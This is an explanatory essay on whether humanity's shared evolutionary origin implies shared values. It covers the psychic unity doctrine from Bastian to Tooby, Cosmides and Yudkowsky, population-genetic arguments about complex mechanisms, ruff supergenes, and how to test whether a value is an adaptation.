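# Adaptationism and the psychological unity of humankind: what shared evolution implies about shared values

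## Three claims about evolution, minds and values

The psychological unity of humankind is the thesis that all humans, whatever their culture or ancestry, have the same basic mental makeup. Nineteenth-century anthropologists called it the psychic unity of mankind. Since about 1990, evolutionary psychologists, who explain the mind as a product of natural selection, have defended a version of it on biological grounds. They are adaptationists, which means they think selection explains most of what matters about an organism, including people's beliefs and values as well as how their bodies work. Some writers go further and conclude that human values are fundamentally the same, or would become the same if people knew more and reflected longer.

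An imagined case shows how far the thesis is from establishing that conclusion. One person lives in a camp of hunters where custom requires a man to share his kill with everybody. Another keeps a shop in a large city. Both get angry at cheats. They hear about a hunter in such a camp who secretly gave half an antelope to his own children before the others knew of the kill. The camp member is furious because he thinks the hunter has robbed everyone, but the shopkeeper sees a father feeding his family with meat he caught himself. They then hear about a clerk who gave a job to his cousin over a better-qualified stranger. This time the shopkeeper is angry because he thinks the clerk has cheated the stranger, while the camp member thinks the clerk has met an obligation to his kin.

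It is unsurprising that both of them feel anger. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), an essay by a writer on artificial intelligence, says that people in every known culture seem to feel anger and show it with the same facial expression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* mentions several mental mechanisms that evolutionary psychologists have proposed, including a "cheater-detection module" specialised for noticing people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Even if both suggestions are right, the camp member and the shopkeeper still disagree about who the cheat is.

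### Origin, likeness and convergence

People discussing such cases tend to conflate three claims. The claim about origin is that selection made our beliefs and values. It may have worked through genes, if ancestors who got angry at cheats left more descendants than those who did not. It may also have worked through culture, since some norms spread further than others by learning and imitation, and the camp's rule about meat could be one that spread. The claim about likeness is that everyone has the same evolved mental mechanisms. The claim about convergence is that people's values therefore agree, or would agree. Its actual form is that values converge over time, and its reflective form is that they would converge under ideal information and reflection, whether or not anyone ever reaches those conditions.

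The claim about origin can be true while the claim about likeness is false, because selection does not always produce uniformity. The standard illustration from game theory is a population of animals that fight over food, in which "hawks" escalate every fight and "doves" retreat. Where doves are common, a hawk wins most of its contests with little risk of injury. Where hawks are common, hawks often injure each other, and a dove does better by retreating. Each type does better when it is rare, so neither disappears. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it can maintain several designs in one species indefinitely. Local conditions can have a similar effect. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, give the examples of the gene for digesting milk sugar, which selection favoured in milk-drinking cultures,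 and the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria. They doubt that much of the heritable variation in human psychology consists of rival strategies like the hawk's and the dove's. But the possibility is enough to show that a trait produced by selection need not be universal.

Likeness can also be true while convergence is false. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish a person's innate psychology, the mechanisms and developmental programs that all humans share, from the manifest psychology that others can observe. The same mechanisms produce different results in different circumstances. One of their examples is a conditional strategy that everyone has, which makes a person aggressive where others victimise the passive and peaceful where aggression is punished. Two people with the same innate psychology could therefore have opposite habits, and perhaps opposite opinions about whether a person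 ought to hit back.

Identical circumstances would not guarantee agreement either. Tooby and Cosmides discuss a hypothetical mechanism for sexual jealousy, which responds to signs of a partner's infidelity and drives off competitors. If two men with this mechanism love the same woman, each wants the other gone, and they quarrel partly because they share the mechanism.

### Adaptations, by-products and noise

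The claim about origin needs care, because selection can produce a trait without having favoured it. Tooby and Cosmides sort an organism's features into adaptations, by-products of adaptations, and random noise, and they allow that a trait may be a mixture of these.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors, or their relatives, to reproduce. In Tooby and Cosmides' fuller definition, the trait develops according to genetic instructions, which became established in the population because the trait interacted with stable features of the environment in a way that promoted reproduction. An adaptation need not be useful now, and evolutionary psychologists generally hold that many mental mechanisms suit our ancestors' surroundings better than our own. The standard of success is reproduction, which Tooby and Cosmides contrast with happiness, social harmony, health, long life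 and self-actualisation, all of which a psychologist might more naturally take to be what a mind is for. If anger at cheats is an adaptation, it helped some people's genes to spread, but that does not show that the anger is justified or that it makes anybody's life go better.

A by-product is a trait that comes along with an adaptation but was not itself favoured by selection. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of the whiteness of bone. Selection favoured bone for its rigidity, and the material happens to be white. The redness of blood is another example. Some human concerns might also be by-products. Tenderness towards a puppy, for instance, could be a by-product of whatever makes adults look after infants. Natural selection would then help explain the tenderness, even though it never helped any ancestor have more descendants.

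The rest is noise, which comes from mutation, changes in the environment and rare circumstances. It disturbs a design without serving any function.

Each of these categories has a rough test. The evidence for an adaptation is what biologists call special design, meaning that many parts fit together, and fit the environment, in a way that solves a problem of survival or reproduction and that chance would be unlikely to produce. A feature that everyone shares but that has no apparent function is probably a by-product, and variation without any pattern is probably noise. Universality alone is therefore weak evidence of adaptation. All human bones are rigid and white, but only the rigidity is an adaptation, and a value found in every society might likewise be a by-product.

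### Inherited and heritable

"Genetic" has two meanings in this literature, and they can give opposite answers to the same question. When people ask whether a trait is genetic they usually want to know whether it is inherited, that is, whether a person has it because of information in human DNA. Behaviour geneticists, who study the causes of differences between individuals, mean something narrower. Their central measure is heritability, the share of the differences between people in one population that goes with genetic differences between them:

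heritability = variation in the trait that goes with genetic differences ÷ total variation in the trait

Tooby and Cosmides use the number of human legs to show that a trait can be inherited without being heritable. The human genome specifies two legs. Virtually every baby has two, so there are no differences at birth for genetic differences to explain, and most of the differences among adults come from accidents and disease. The heritability of having two legs is therefore zero. They say the same is true of having a prefrontal cortex, haemoglobin, an immune system or the capacity for language.

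Selection needs heritable variation, because a variant can spread only if parents pass it on. But as the better variant spreads, the alternatives disappear, and once everybody has it, the trait's heritability is zero even though it still has a genetic basis. Tooby and Cosmides think that critics of evolutionary explanations confuse the input of this process with its output when they demand proof that a trait is heritable before accepting that it evolved. They conclude that, outside special cases such as frequency-dependent selection, heritable variation in a trait is generally a sign that the variation has no adaptive significance.

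So a finding that an attitude is highly heritable would be about differences in that attitude among people in the population studied, and would leave open whether the attitude has any evolved function. An attitude with zero heritability could still be as innate as having legs.

### Architecture and parameters

People are not identical, so anyone who claims they are alike has to specify in what respect. Tooby and Cosmides hold that people share the design, or architecture, of their mental mechanisms, but that quantities within that design, which we can call parameters, can vary.

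They illustrate the point with anger. They assume that all humans have a complex mechanism that regulates aggression, and that genetic differences have changed how much provocation triggers it. Some people would then have a "shorter fuse" than others, and the length of the fuse would be heritable, but the mechanism itself would be universal and have zero heritability. Stomachs likewise differ from person to person in size, shape and acidity, yet every normal person has one, built on the same plan and connected to the same organs.

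Circumstances, as well as genes, can set a parameter. In another of Tooby and Cosmides' examples, a man whom others find less attractive than his wife is always at risk of losing her, so it may come to take less evidence to make him jealous. They also allow for small differences between populations in the average setting, because they think it unlikely that the best threshold for anger was the same everywhere people have lived.

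Tooby and Cosmides rule out a difference in kind. They hold that any two people of the same sex and age should have nearly the same overall functional architecture. The qualification matters because men and women, like children and adults, differ in coordinated ways, and Tooby and Cosmides expect some mental mechanisms to differ accordingly.

The camp member and the shopkeeper disagree about which acts count as cheating, and each presumably learned the answer from the people around them. They could disagree this way even if they had the same mental machinery and the same temper, so their dispute does not fit neatly under either heading. A value may thus belong to the architecture, reflect the setting of a parameter, or be learned. The claim that human minds are alike concerns only the architecture.

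### The history of psychic unity

The idea that human minds are everywhere the same has ancient roots. Its modern history began with the German ethnographer Adolf Bastian (1826–1905), a ship's doctor who spent some twenty-five years travelling and founded Berlin's ethnological museum. Two encyclopedia entries titled *Bastian, Adolf*, by Herbert Baldus and Klaus-Peter Köpping, describe the theory he first outlined in the three-volume *Der Mensch in der Geschichte* (1860). Bastian held that all individuals share a small stock of "elementary ideas" because of the psychic unity of mankind. He compared the elementary idea to the chemist's element and the botanist's cell. Travellers can directly observe only "folk ideas", the ways in which particular peoples see the world, which vary with physical surroundings and historical events. A scholar could infer the uniformity behind them only after allowing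 for geography and history.

Bastian accepted the claim about likeness but not the Darwinian claim about origin, and he was hostile to Darwin's theory. One of his fiercest opponents was Ernst Haeckel, the leading Darwinian in Germany, who believed that the main human races descended from different species of ape. So in the 1870s a person could cite evolution against the unity of the human mind.

In anthropology the doctrine served mainly as an alternative to ranking peoples. Sheehan (2021) recounts in *Psychological anthropology and medical anthropology* that scholars of the time commonly divided the world into civilised and savage peoples and credited the latter with lesser mental capacities, which some tried to infer from skull shape. Edward Tylor, in *Primitive Culture* (1871), argued for the "homogenous nature" of mankind. He held that so-called primitive peoples were at a different stage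 of development but had all the abilities of the civilised. Franz Boas, a principal founder of American anthropology, warned in 1901 against confusing the development of culture with the development of the mind, and advised his colleagues to look for similarity in psychological processes rather than in outward customs. The French scholar Lucien Lévy-Bruhl, however, continued to argue that the "primitive mind" was prelogical.

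Boas learned the doctrine from Bastian and taught it to his own students, according to AnthroBase's *Postulate of the psychic unity of mankind*. Anthropologists today generally accept psychic unity, but their theories no longer rely on it much, according to Lancaster University's *Psychic unity of mankind*. Interest in the doctrine seems to have faded because it became so widely accepted.

Tooby and Cosmides took up the claim of psychological unity again in 1990 because genetics had made it look doubtful. From the mid-1960s, molecular methods had revealed enormous genetic variation within species, including humans, and some behaviour geneticists questioned whether a single human nature was worth describing. Tooby and Cosmides replied that because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, complex machinery cannot be present in only some people. Their argument gave the claim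 a Darwinian foundation that Bastian would not have wanted. The research tradition that grew up around their work remains controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of biology broadly agree that it is deeply flawed, though they need not deny that evolution bears on psychology. Human behavioural ecologists explain behaviour in evolutionary terms without appealing to mental mechanisms.

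Yudkowsky's 2008 essay popularized the genetic argument and gave the thesis its current name, the psychological unity of humankind. "Adaptive homogeneity" is another label for this family of claims, but not an established technical term. Yudkowsky relies on a list of human universals by the anthropologist Donald Brown, which includes joking, storytelling, marriage rituals and making promises. He remarks that an anthropologist who visits a newly discovered tribe might write down its tales but would hardly bother to report that it tells any. Bastian made much the same distinction between folk ideas and elementary ideas.

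Four years earlier Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. So one reader of the essay guessed that psychological unity would serve as a premise for a morality common to all humans. The reader objected that whatever all humans have in common cannot settle a moral dispute between them, because no human could hold a moral position that was contrary to human nature. Yudkowsky answered that the principle was not meant as such a premise. He told another reader that it does not hold for memes, units of culture that supposedly copy themselves from mind to mind as genes do from body to body.

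## The genetic argument that complex mental machinery must be universal

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky concludes that if some members of a species have a complex mental mechanism, practically all of them must have it, apart from differences between the sexes. The argument, which he shares with Tooby and Cosmides, comes from population genetics, the study of how gene frequencies change. He exempts memes because people can change many parts of an idea or a machine at once, while natural selection mostly has to work with one small genetic change after another.

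### How sexual reproduction breaks up a design

Tooby and Cosmides begin with an example from engineering. A car's radiator hose can be any colour without affecting the engine, and a slightly inferior part only makes the engine run slightly worse. But a part of a radically different design stops the engine unless somebody redesigns the other parts to match. Engineers can make all those changes together, but mutations occur at random, so a whole set of matching changes will almost never arise at once, and evolution normally proceeds by small improvements to a design that already works.

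Sex makes things harder. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so a combination that worked well in the parent comes apart in the children. Suppose that two rival designs for some mental mechanism differ at twenty genes, all of which parents pass on independently, and that a person has inherited one full set from each parent. For each gene, an egg or sperm has an even chance of carrying either version. The chance that it carries one of the two sets complete is

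2 × (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 524,000

and nearly all the rest carry a jumble of the two designs.

Yudkowsky gives a similar calculation for a mechanism that is not yet common. It needs six genes, and each is independently present in ten percent of the population. The chance that a person has all six is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a million. If the genes do nothing useful separately, almost nobody who has one of them benefits from it, and selection has almost no tendency to make any of them more common. The same multiplication for other frequencies, and for a mechanism with a hundred genes, gives these figures:

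| Share of people who have each gene | Share who have all 6 | Share who have all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001% | effectively nobody |
| 50% | 1.6% | effectively nobody |
| 90% | 53% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 94% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 90% |

A mechanism that depends on a hundred genes is reliable only if nearly everybody has nearly all of them. Tooby and Cosmides think an organ actually depends on hundreds or thousands of genes.

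Such a mechanism can still evolve if the genes arrive in sequence. Gene A is useful by itself, so it spreads until nearly everyone has it. Gene B is useful only alongside A, but it can now spread because A is already common. Gene C, which depends on both, can then spread too. Yudkowsky points out that this also tends to lock the early genes in place, because a new version of A that would be better in isolation may spoil the effects of B and C. Some genes that control human embryonic development still have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies.

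He concludes that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot. Einstein may have had minor variants that happened to work well together, but each of his children would have inherited only about half of them.

This argument assumes that mental mechanisms are complex, with many interdependent parts that genes specify. Tooby and Cosmides argue that they must be, since seeing an object or cooperating requires intricate procedures, as researchers discover when they try to write them down. Part of their evidence was the difficulty programmers had in getting a computer to move a few blocks around. That evidence is weaker now, because AI systems acquire many such skills by training on data rather than from procedures written for each task. The comparison with bodily organs is better support. But the genetic argument shows only that mechanisms of this kind will be universal.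 We need other evidence to decide whether jealousy, say, or a sense of fairness is one of them.

### Why there is so much genetic variation

If selection makes designs uniform, it is puzzling that people differ genetically as much as they do and that they reproduce sexually. Mixing genes would be pointless if everybody had the same ones. When people's genes differ, mixing them risks breaking a combination that worked, whereas an organism that cloned itself would keep its design intact.

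Tooby and Cosmides answer both puzzles with the pathogen theory of sex, which several biologists had developed in the 1980s. Pathogens reproduce so fast that they may go through nearly a million generations in one host's lifetime, which gives them time to adapt closely to the host's proteins. If the host reproduced by cloning, its pathogens would be equally well adapted to its offspring. Sexual reproduction gives each child a new combination of proteins, so the pathogens have to adapt again. Pathogens also tend to adapt to whichever proteins are common, so an individual with a rare variant has an advantage for as long as the variant stays rare. This form of frequency-dependent selection, acting on many genes at once, would build up enormous biochemical differences between individuals.

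They explain how this is compatible with a uniform design by imagining three houses built to a single plan, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the brick one next door, but the layouts are identical for the people who live in them. On this view, human bodies have the same layout in different materials. A pathogen's survival depends on the materials, while the working of an organ depends mostly on the layout.

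The theory also fits the way genetic variation is distributed. People catch diseases from their neighbours, so it helps to be genetically different from them, and selection would favour rare variants that enter a group from outside. Tooby and Cosmides cite estimates that 85 percent of genetic variation lies within groups, 8 percent between tribes or nations of the same "race", and only 7 percent between "races". Ideas about local selection might have led one to expect the reverse.

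These protein differences have psychological side effects. Tooby and Cosmides compare their effect to that of ten thousand microscopic lesions placed at random in each of a set of otherwise identical brains. The results would be small differences in tastes, talents, activity levels and emotional thresholds, most of them by-products of the contest with disease. If pathogens were not the main reason for human genetic diversity, Tooby and Cosmides would need another source for the variation, but the argument that recombination breaks up complex designs, including the multiplication in the table, would be unaffected.

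### Different designs from the same genes

Men and women have different reproductive organs, and each set of organs needs the coordinated action of thousands of genes. If only women had the genes for a uterus and only men had the genes for male organs, their children would inherit half of each collection and would be sterile intermediates. This does not happen, because both sexes have nearly all the genes for both sets of organs. A gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch that determines which of the two developmental programs runs.

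The switch between designs can also be environmental. The temperature at which the eggs develop usually determines sex in alligators and silverside fish, and diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen. Designs can also change with age, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly with the same genes. So Tooby and Cosmides can allow very different designs within one species, provided that every member has the genes for all of them.

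Tooby and Cosmides expect most switches in human psychology to be environmental. A genetic switch commits an individual at conception, before there is any sign of what the surroundings will be like, while a mechanism that responds to cues can fit behaviour to the surroundings. A genetic switch makes more sense where the body has to specialise early, as with the sexes, or where no reliable cue exists. They discuss, among other examples, Draper and Harpending's proposal that a father's absence is a cue to a young girl that she lives in a polygynous society, and shifts her towards earlier sexual activity and less investment in each child. This is a conditional strategy, so girls who follow different paths would have the same machinery.

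A conditional strategy can also make behaviour heritable without any genetic difference in the strategy. Suppose everyone has a mechanism that makes them aggressive when aggression is likely to succeed. Large, strong people will then be aggressive more often. If size and strength are heritable, aggressiveness will be too, even though everyone has the same mechanism. Tooby and Cosmides call this reactive heritability, so a heritable difference in behaviour does not by itself show that people have different mental mechanisms.

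Yudkowsky is stricter and allows only one exception to psychological unity, for cases in which selection pushes men and women in opposite directions. He argues that if a developmental gene determined which of two complex designs a person had, one design would presumably be better and would drive out the other long before either became complex. This doesn't happen with the sexes because neither can drive the other to extinction.

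### How common does gene A have to be?

A reader of his essay replied that gene B can spread when gene A is present in only 20 percent of the population, so long as B does no harm in everyone else. Let *p* be the share of people with A, *b* the benefit of B to those who have A, and *c* the cost of B to those who do not. Then

average advantage of B = *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

If B raises reproductive success by 5 percent in the one person in five who has A and does no harm in the others, its average advantage is 0.2 × 5, or 1 percent. That is small but enough for selection to act on. In the simplest model, a gene with a steady 1 percent advantage goes from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in roughly 920 generations, compared with about 190 for a gene with a 5 percent advantage. But if B lowers reproductive success by more than 1.25 percent in the four people in five who lack A,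 the harm outweighs the benefit and B disappears.

So Yudkowsky overstates the point when he says A must be nearly universal before B comes under substantial selection. His argument is stronger when a gene depends on several others. If a gene needs five others, and each is independently present in 20 percent of people, only 0.032 percent of the gene's carriers will have all five. The same 5 percent benefit then averages 0.0016 percent among carriers, which is too small to outweigh chance fluctuations in all but very large populations.

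The objection also concerns how a mechanism spreads more than where it ends up. If A is advantageous too, both genes spread until everybody has them, and the mechanism is still universal. But if something keeps A at 20 percent, B, C and D can still spread to everyone, though they will have their effect only in people who have A. A then acts as a switch, and a minority of the species has a complex mechanism that the majority does not use. Because only A is rare, nobody has to inherit a whole set of matching rare genes.

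### Selection that keeps A at 20 percent

Frequency-dependent selection could do this, and the hawks and doves show how. Suppose the food they fight over is worth *V* and an injury costs *C*, with *C* greater than *V*. A hawk that meets a dove gets *V*, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get *V*/2 each on average. Two hawks fight until one is hurt, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. If *h* is the share of hawks, the average payoffs are

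hawk: *h*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *h*)*V*

dove: (1 − *h*)*V*/2

Hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks, *h*, equals *V*/*C*. If food adds 2 to fitness and an injury subtracts 10, the population settles at 20 percent hawks. Yudkowsky asked why both versions of a switch would persist. Here they persist because neither design is better at every frequency.

The calculation doesn't show what mechanisms the animals have, though. A fifth of them could be born hawks, or every animal could have the same mechanism and play hawk a fifth of the time. Every animal could also assess its opponent and fight only when it seems likely to win, which would change the payoffs but still require only one design. The mathematics of stable frequencies is therefore not evidence that there are different kinds of people.

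For human personality, Tooby and Cosmides ask for three kinds of evidence. Several traits have to vary together as a package. The package has to make adaptive sense, as it would if large, strong people were aggressive and small, weak people restrained. And the package's benefit has to fall as it becomes more common, in a way that predicts the proportions found. They regard it as vague speculation to say that impulsive extraverts need a few prudent introverts to rescue them, and that introverts need someone to push them into risky but rewarding ventures. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that met all three standards.

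These are reasonable standards for claiming that personality types are adaptations. But failing to meet them is weaker evidence that the types do not exist, particularly since nobody can measure how introversion affected the reproductive success of Pleistocene hunters.

### The ruff

Tooby and Cosmides say that alternative designs within a species cannot, in principle, come from sets of genes that some individuals have and others lack, because recombination would break up the sets. In a footnote, they add that linkage can keep a very small number of interacting genes together for a time, but that nobody has observed this for twenty, fifty or a hundred genes, and that they do not expect it.

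The ruff is a wading bird whose males gather on display grounds to attract females. There are three kinds of male. Independents have dark plumage and defend courts of about one square metre. Satellites have white plumage and hold no territory, but display alongside an independent on his court and mate when they can. Faeders are small, look like females and do not display. They have disproportionately large testes and sneak copulations. *A comparison of the association between large haplotype blocks under selection* puts independents at 80 to 95 percent of males, and faeders make up about 1 percent.

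A male ruff keeps his type for life and inherits it as if a single gene controlled it. Küpper, Stocks and colleagues (2015), in *A supergene determines highly divergent male reproductive morphs in the ruff*, traced the difference to a supergene, a block of neighbouring genes inherited as a unit. Lamichhaney (2016) identified the block as an inversion, a stretch of about 4.5 million DNA letters, containing around a hundred genes, that flipped end to end some 3.8 million years ago. A flipped stretch does not exchange genes normally with an unflipped one, so variants that accumulate inside it stay together. The satellite version arose later from a rare exchange of material between the two arrangements.

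Tooby and Cosmides were therefore wrong about the general principle. An inversion can protect a set of genes from recombination, and the set can then diverge until its carriers look and behave quite differently from other members of their sex. *Genetic and Molecular Basis of Feather Diversity in Birds* describes another example besides the ruff, the white-throated sparrow, which has white-striped and tan-striped forms in both sexes. Over a thousand genes in its supergene differ markedly between the forms. One version of the supergene probably came from another species through interbreeding, so its genes seem to have evolved together before entering the sparrow population as a block.

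It is less clear how much of a ruff's character depends on the hundred genes working together. Independents have a lot of testosterone in their blood, while satellites and faeders have little testosterone but a lot of androstenedione, a weaker hormone. To find the source of this difference, Loveland, Zemella and colleagues (2025), in *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*, compared gene activity in the birds' brains, glands, livers and testes. One gene in the inversion, HSD17B2, stood out. It makes an enzyme that turns testosterone into androstenedione, and in laboratory tests the faeders' version did so more than three times as efficiently as the independents' version. Surprisingly, satellites and faeders had seven to eight times as much testosterone in their testes as independents did. But the gene was also highly active in their blood and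 almost inactive in the blood of independents, which would explain why they have so little testosterone in circulation.

A single gene with such wide hormonal effects is rather like a switch. Loveland and colleagues found 1,762 genes whose activity differed between faeders and independents in at least some tissue, and most of these must lie outside the inversion, which contains only about a hundred genes. So the types differ largely in how they use shared genes, as Tooby and Cosmides would expect. The researchers suggest that the hormonal change may underlie the difference in aggression, but they did not alter HSD17B2 in living birds, so the study does not settle whether the gene explains the behaviour.

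Supergenes also have harmful effects that help explain why they are not everywhere. A ruff that inherits two inverted copies dies, so satellites and faeders always have one inverted copy and one normal one. *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* found that, in a captive population, females with the faeder version laid at a lower rate, had smaller eggs and lost more of their young than females without the inversion. It suggests that the faeder version survives because individual faeder males have more offspring than the average male, but this is an inference from the females' poor performance. Harmful mutations can also build up in the block because there is no recombination to separate good variants from bad ones. This seems to have happened in the sparrow, although McGrath (2023), in *Highlight*, reports a study that found surprisingly few harmful mutations in the ruff.

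According to *A dominant allele controls development into female mimic male and diminutive female ruffs*, alternative mating types in most species result from flexible development or behaviour, though genetic types occur in many different groups of animals. The footnote by Tooby and Cosmides is old evidence about humans, since nobody had sequenced a human genome in 1990. The pattern of inheritance is a better reason for doubt. If a human personality type depended on an inversion like the ruff's, about half the children of anyone who had it would have it too, and it would be conspicuous in family trees, but ordinary personality traits do not run in families like that.

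### Types without a supergene

Flanagan and Alonzo (2024), in *Supergenes are not necessary to explain the maintenance of complex alternative phenotypes*, used simulations to test whether distinct types need a supergene. Each simulated male either courted females or did not, and either cared for young or did not. Between 8 and 64 genes influenced each trait. The genes' effects added up, and a male courted if his total for courtship passed a threshold. Males that did not court could reproduce only by sneaking fertilisations. In some runs the genes were scattered over several chromosomes, and in others they sat together in a supergene, a block that did not recombine.

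Whether the genes were scattered or grouped in a supergene made little difference. Under conditions that favoured variety, two kinds of male usually survived after 12,000 generations, those that courted and cared for young and those that cared for young without courting. The courting males settled at about 51 percent with scattered genes and 49 percent with a supergene. Many combinations of genes could produce a courting male, so recombination could shuffle the genes without eliminating the type.

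This does not refute the argument about complex machinery, because the simulated genes were not interdependent. Each added or subtracted a little, and no male needed a particular set. Flanagan and Alonzo also assumed that a male above the threshold would know how to court. They show that many small genetic differences can divide a population into distinct types if their combined effect is subject to a threshold. In the terms of Tooby and Cosmides, the courtship machinery could be universal while a parameter determines who uses it. But that parameter would then determine which of two whole ways of life a male follows, which is more than one might expect from a "quantitative" difference.

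### Persistent differences in personality

Evolutionists have long disagreed about how much adaptive genetic variation there is in humans. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson objected to Tooby and Cosmides's picture in *Adaptive Genetic Variation and Human Evolutionary Psychology* (1994). He argued that animal populations often contain adaptive genetic differences as well as flexible responses to circumstances, and that psychologists should not assume that humans have only the flexible responses. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, because Tooby and Cosmides had already allowed for adaptive differences that depend on one gene or a few, or that adjust the strength of an existing process. They also mentioned the biologist W. D. Hamilton's suggestion that the variety of niches in human social life might favour genetic variety in psychological traits. But they thought such differences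 accounted for the smallest part of human genetic variation, while Wilson thought they deserved much more attention.

In *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality* (2007), Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller considered three processes that could keep heritable differences in a population. The differences might be neutral, so that selection does not act on them. Selection might actively maintain several variants because the best one depends on circumstances or on what others are doing. Or there might be a balance between mutation and selection, in which harmful variants keep appearing about as fast as selection removes them.

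In a simple case, if mutation creates a harmful variant of a gene at a rate *u* per generation, and each copy reduces reproductive success by a fraction *s*, mutation and selection balance when the variant's frequency is about *u*/*s*. With a mutation rate of one in 100,000 and a 1 percent reduction in reproductive success, one copy of the gene in a thousand is harmful. If a mental ability depends on a thousand such genes, and everyone has two copies of each, the average person carries two harmful variants. Some people carry none and others four or five, so everyone would have the same mechanism, but it would work better in some people than in others.

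Penke, Denissen and Miller thought this best explained differences in intelligence. For personality traits such as extraversion, they preferred the idea that selection maintains variation because different levels of a trait are advantageous in different physical and social settings. One reply, drawn from the 1990 argument, is that if the best level of extraversion depends on the setting, a mechanism that adjusted to the setting would usually do better than genes that fix the level at conception. Tooby and Cosmides also note that selection for an intermediate level eventually removes variation. Anyone defending maintained variation has to show that the advantages really do shift between levels or favour rare ones, and that cues about the setting are too unreliable for people to adjust. Psychopathy raises the same choice of explanations, since it could be a strategy that succeeds when rare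 or a fault in machinery that everyone shares.

The outcome of this debate has limited bearing on psychological unity, because on any of the three accounts introverts and extraverts could have the same social emotions with different settings.

### Shared mechanisms with different settings

Another reader of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* thought this made the principle empty. Everybody may be capable of pity, he wrote, but the amount they feel can be anything from zero to some unknown maximum, and in some people the mechanism is broken. So we can't predict how much pity anyone will feel just from knowing that humans share the capacity.

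The principle that complex mental machinery must be universal does rule some things out. It would be very surprising to find a family or tribe with an elaborate emotion that no other humans had the machinery for. We can also expect to recognise the emotions of strangers, and expect those emotions to respond to broadly the same kinds of events as ours. But we cannot infer from the principle how strongly a shared mechanism will operate, and for values that is often what counts. Suppose two people both care about helping relatives and treating strangers fairly, and they are judging a clerk who hired his cousin over a stranger. They agree that the cousin gained as much as the stranger lost. If one gives kinship twice the weight of fairness and the other does the reverse, the first will approve of the hiring and the second will condemn it, even though they share both concerns and agree on the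 facts.

The recombination argument does not imply that people give equal weight to concerns such as fairness. It applies to sets of interdependent genes, whereas a single gene that makes a person slightly more sensitive to unfairness can persist or disappear without disturbing the rest of the design. Tooby and Cosmides expect people to vary most where variation made the least difference to ancestral reproduction. People have tended to quarrel over their beliefs about gods and spirits, which Tooby and Cosmides say vary more than the desire to keep breathing.

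## Testing whether a value is an adaptation

We cannot tell from the recombination argument which human values depend on complex machinery, so anyone who thinks that a particular value is an adaptation needs evidence about that value.

For a value to be an adaptation, its design must have made a difference to reproduction. A value can be useful without meeting this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of sea turtles, which bury their eggs by digging with their forelegs, although the forelegs are not adaptations for building nests. Showing that people who hold the value have more children is not enough either. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objected to equating natural selection with mere differences in reproduction, since the number of offspring a person has is partly luck.

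### From an ancestral problem to a prediction

In ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible*, the anthropologist Edward Hagen lists the evidence evolutionary psychologists look for. Our ancestors must have faced a certain problem, and solving it must have helped them reproduce. People today must be able to solve precisely that problem, and the ability must develop reliably in nearly everyone, or nearly everyone of one sex.

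Sex between brothers and sisters poses such a problem. Many people carry a genetic variant that is harmless in one copy but can kill a child who inherits two. Suppose a man carries such a variant. His full sister has a one in two chance of carrying it too, and if she does, any child they have together has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies, so the overall risk is 1/2 × 1/4, or one in eight. If he has a child with an unrelated woman, and one person in a hundred carries the variant, the risk is 1/100 × 1/4, or one in 400. Ancestors who found their siblings unattractive would have lost fewer children.

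So far this is only a reason to expect some kind of aversion. Nobody can inspect a relative's genes, so a mechanism for avoiding incest would have to rely on a cue. In 1891 the Finnish sociologist Edward Westermarck proposed that the cue is living together in early childhood. His hypothesis predicts that unrelated children who grow up together will not be sexually attracted to each other as adults, and that siblings who grow up apart will lack the usual aversion. These cases, in which the cue is misleading, are the most informative. If people avoided incest simply because they knew who their relatives were, we would expect the opposite result in both.

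The aversion might also have other explanations. Children might learn it from adults, or it might be a by-product of a general tendency to lose interest in whatever is familiar. Genetic drift, or chance change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next, can also make a variant universal, though it is unlikely to produce many parts that work together to solve a particular problem.

### Gould and Lewontin's critique

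Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, complained that biologists too often ignored explanations other than adaptation. They described an "adaptationist programme" that divides an organism into separate traits and proposes an adaptive story for each, looking for another story if the first fails. They said adaptationists explain a less than ideal trait as a compromise between competing demands, and so treat even imperfection as evidence of adaptation.

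"The Spandrels of San Marco" takes its title from St Mark's in Venice, whose domes rest on arches. Where two arches meet, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. Any architect who puts a dome on arches gets these spaces, wanted or not, but artists filled them with mosaics that fit so beautifully that a visitor might think the building was planned around them. Some human concerns could likewise be by-products of other traits. A creature that can imagine the future and wants to live will probably dread death years in advance, even if the dread never helped any of its ancestors.

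Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the paper was an attack on the notion that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, not on natural selection itself, "which obviously happens". Few adaptationists would defend that notion, and George Williams, one of their heroes, had warned in 1966 against attributing adaptations too freely. Adaptationists also point out that claims about by-products need evidence. Someone who calls the dread of death a by-product has to say what it is a by-product of, and why one produces the other.

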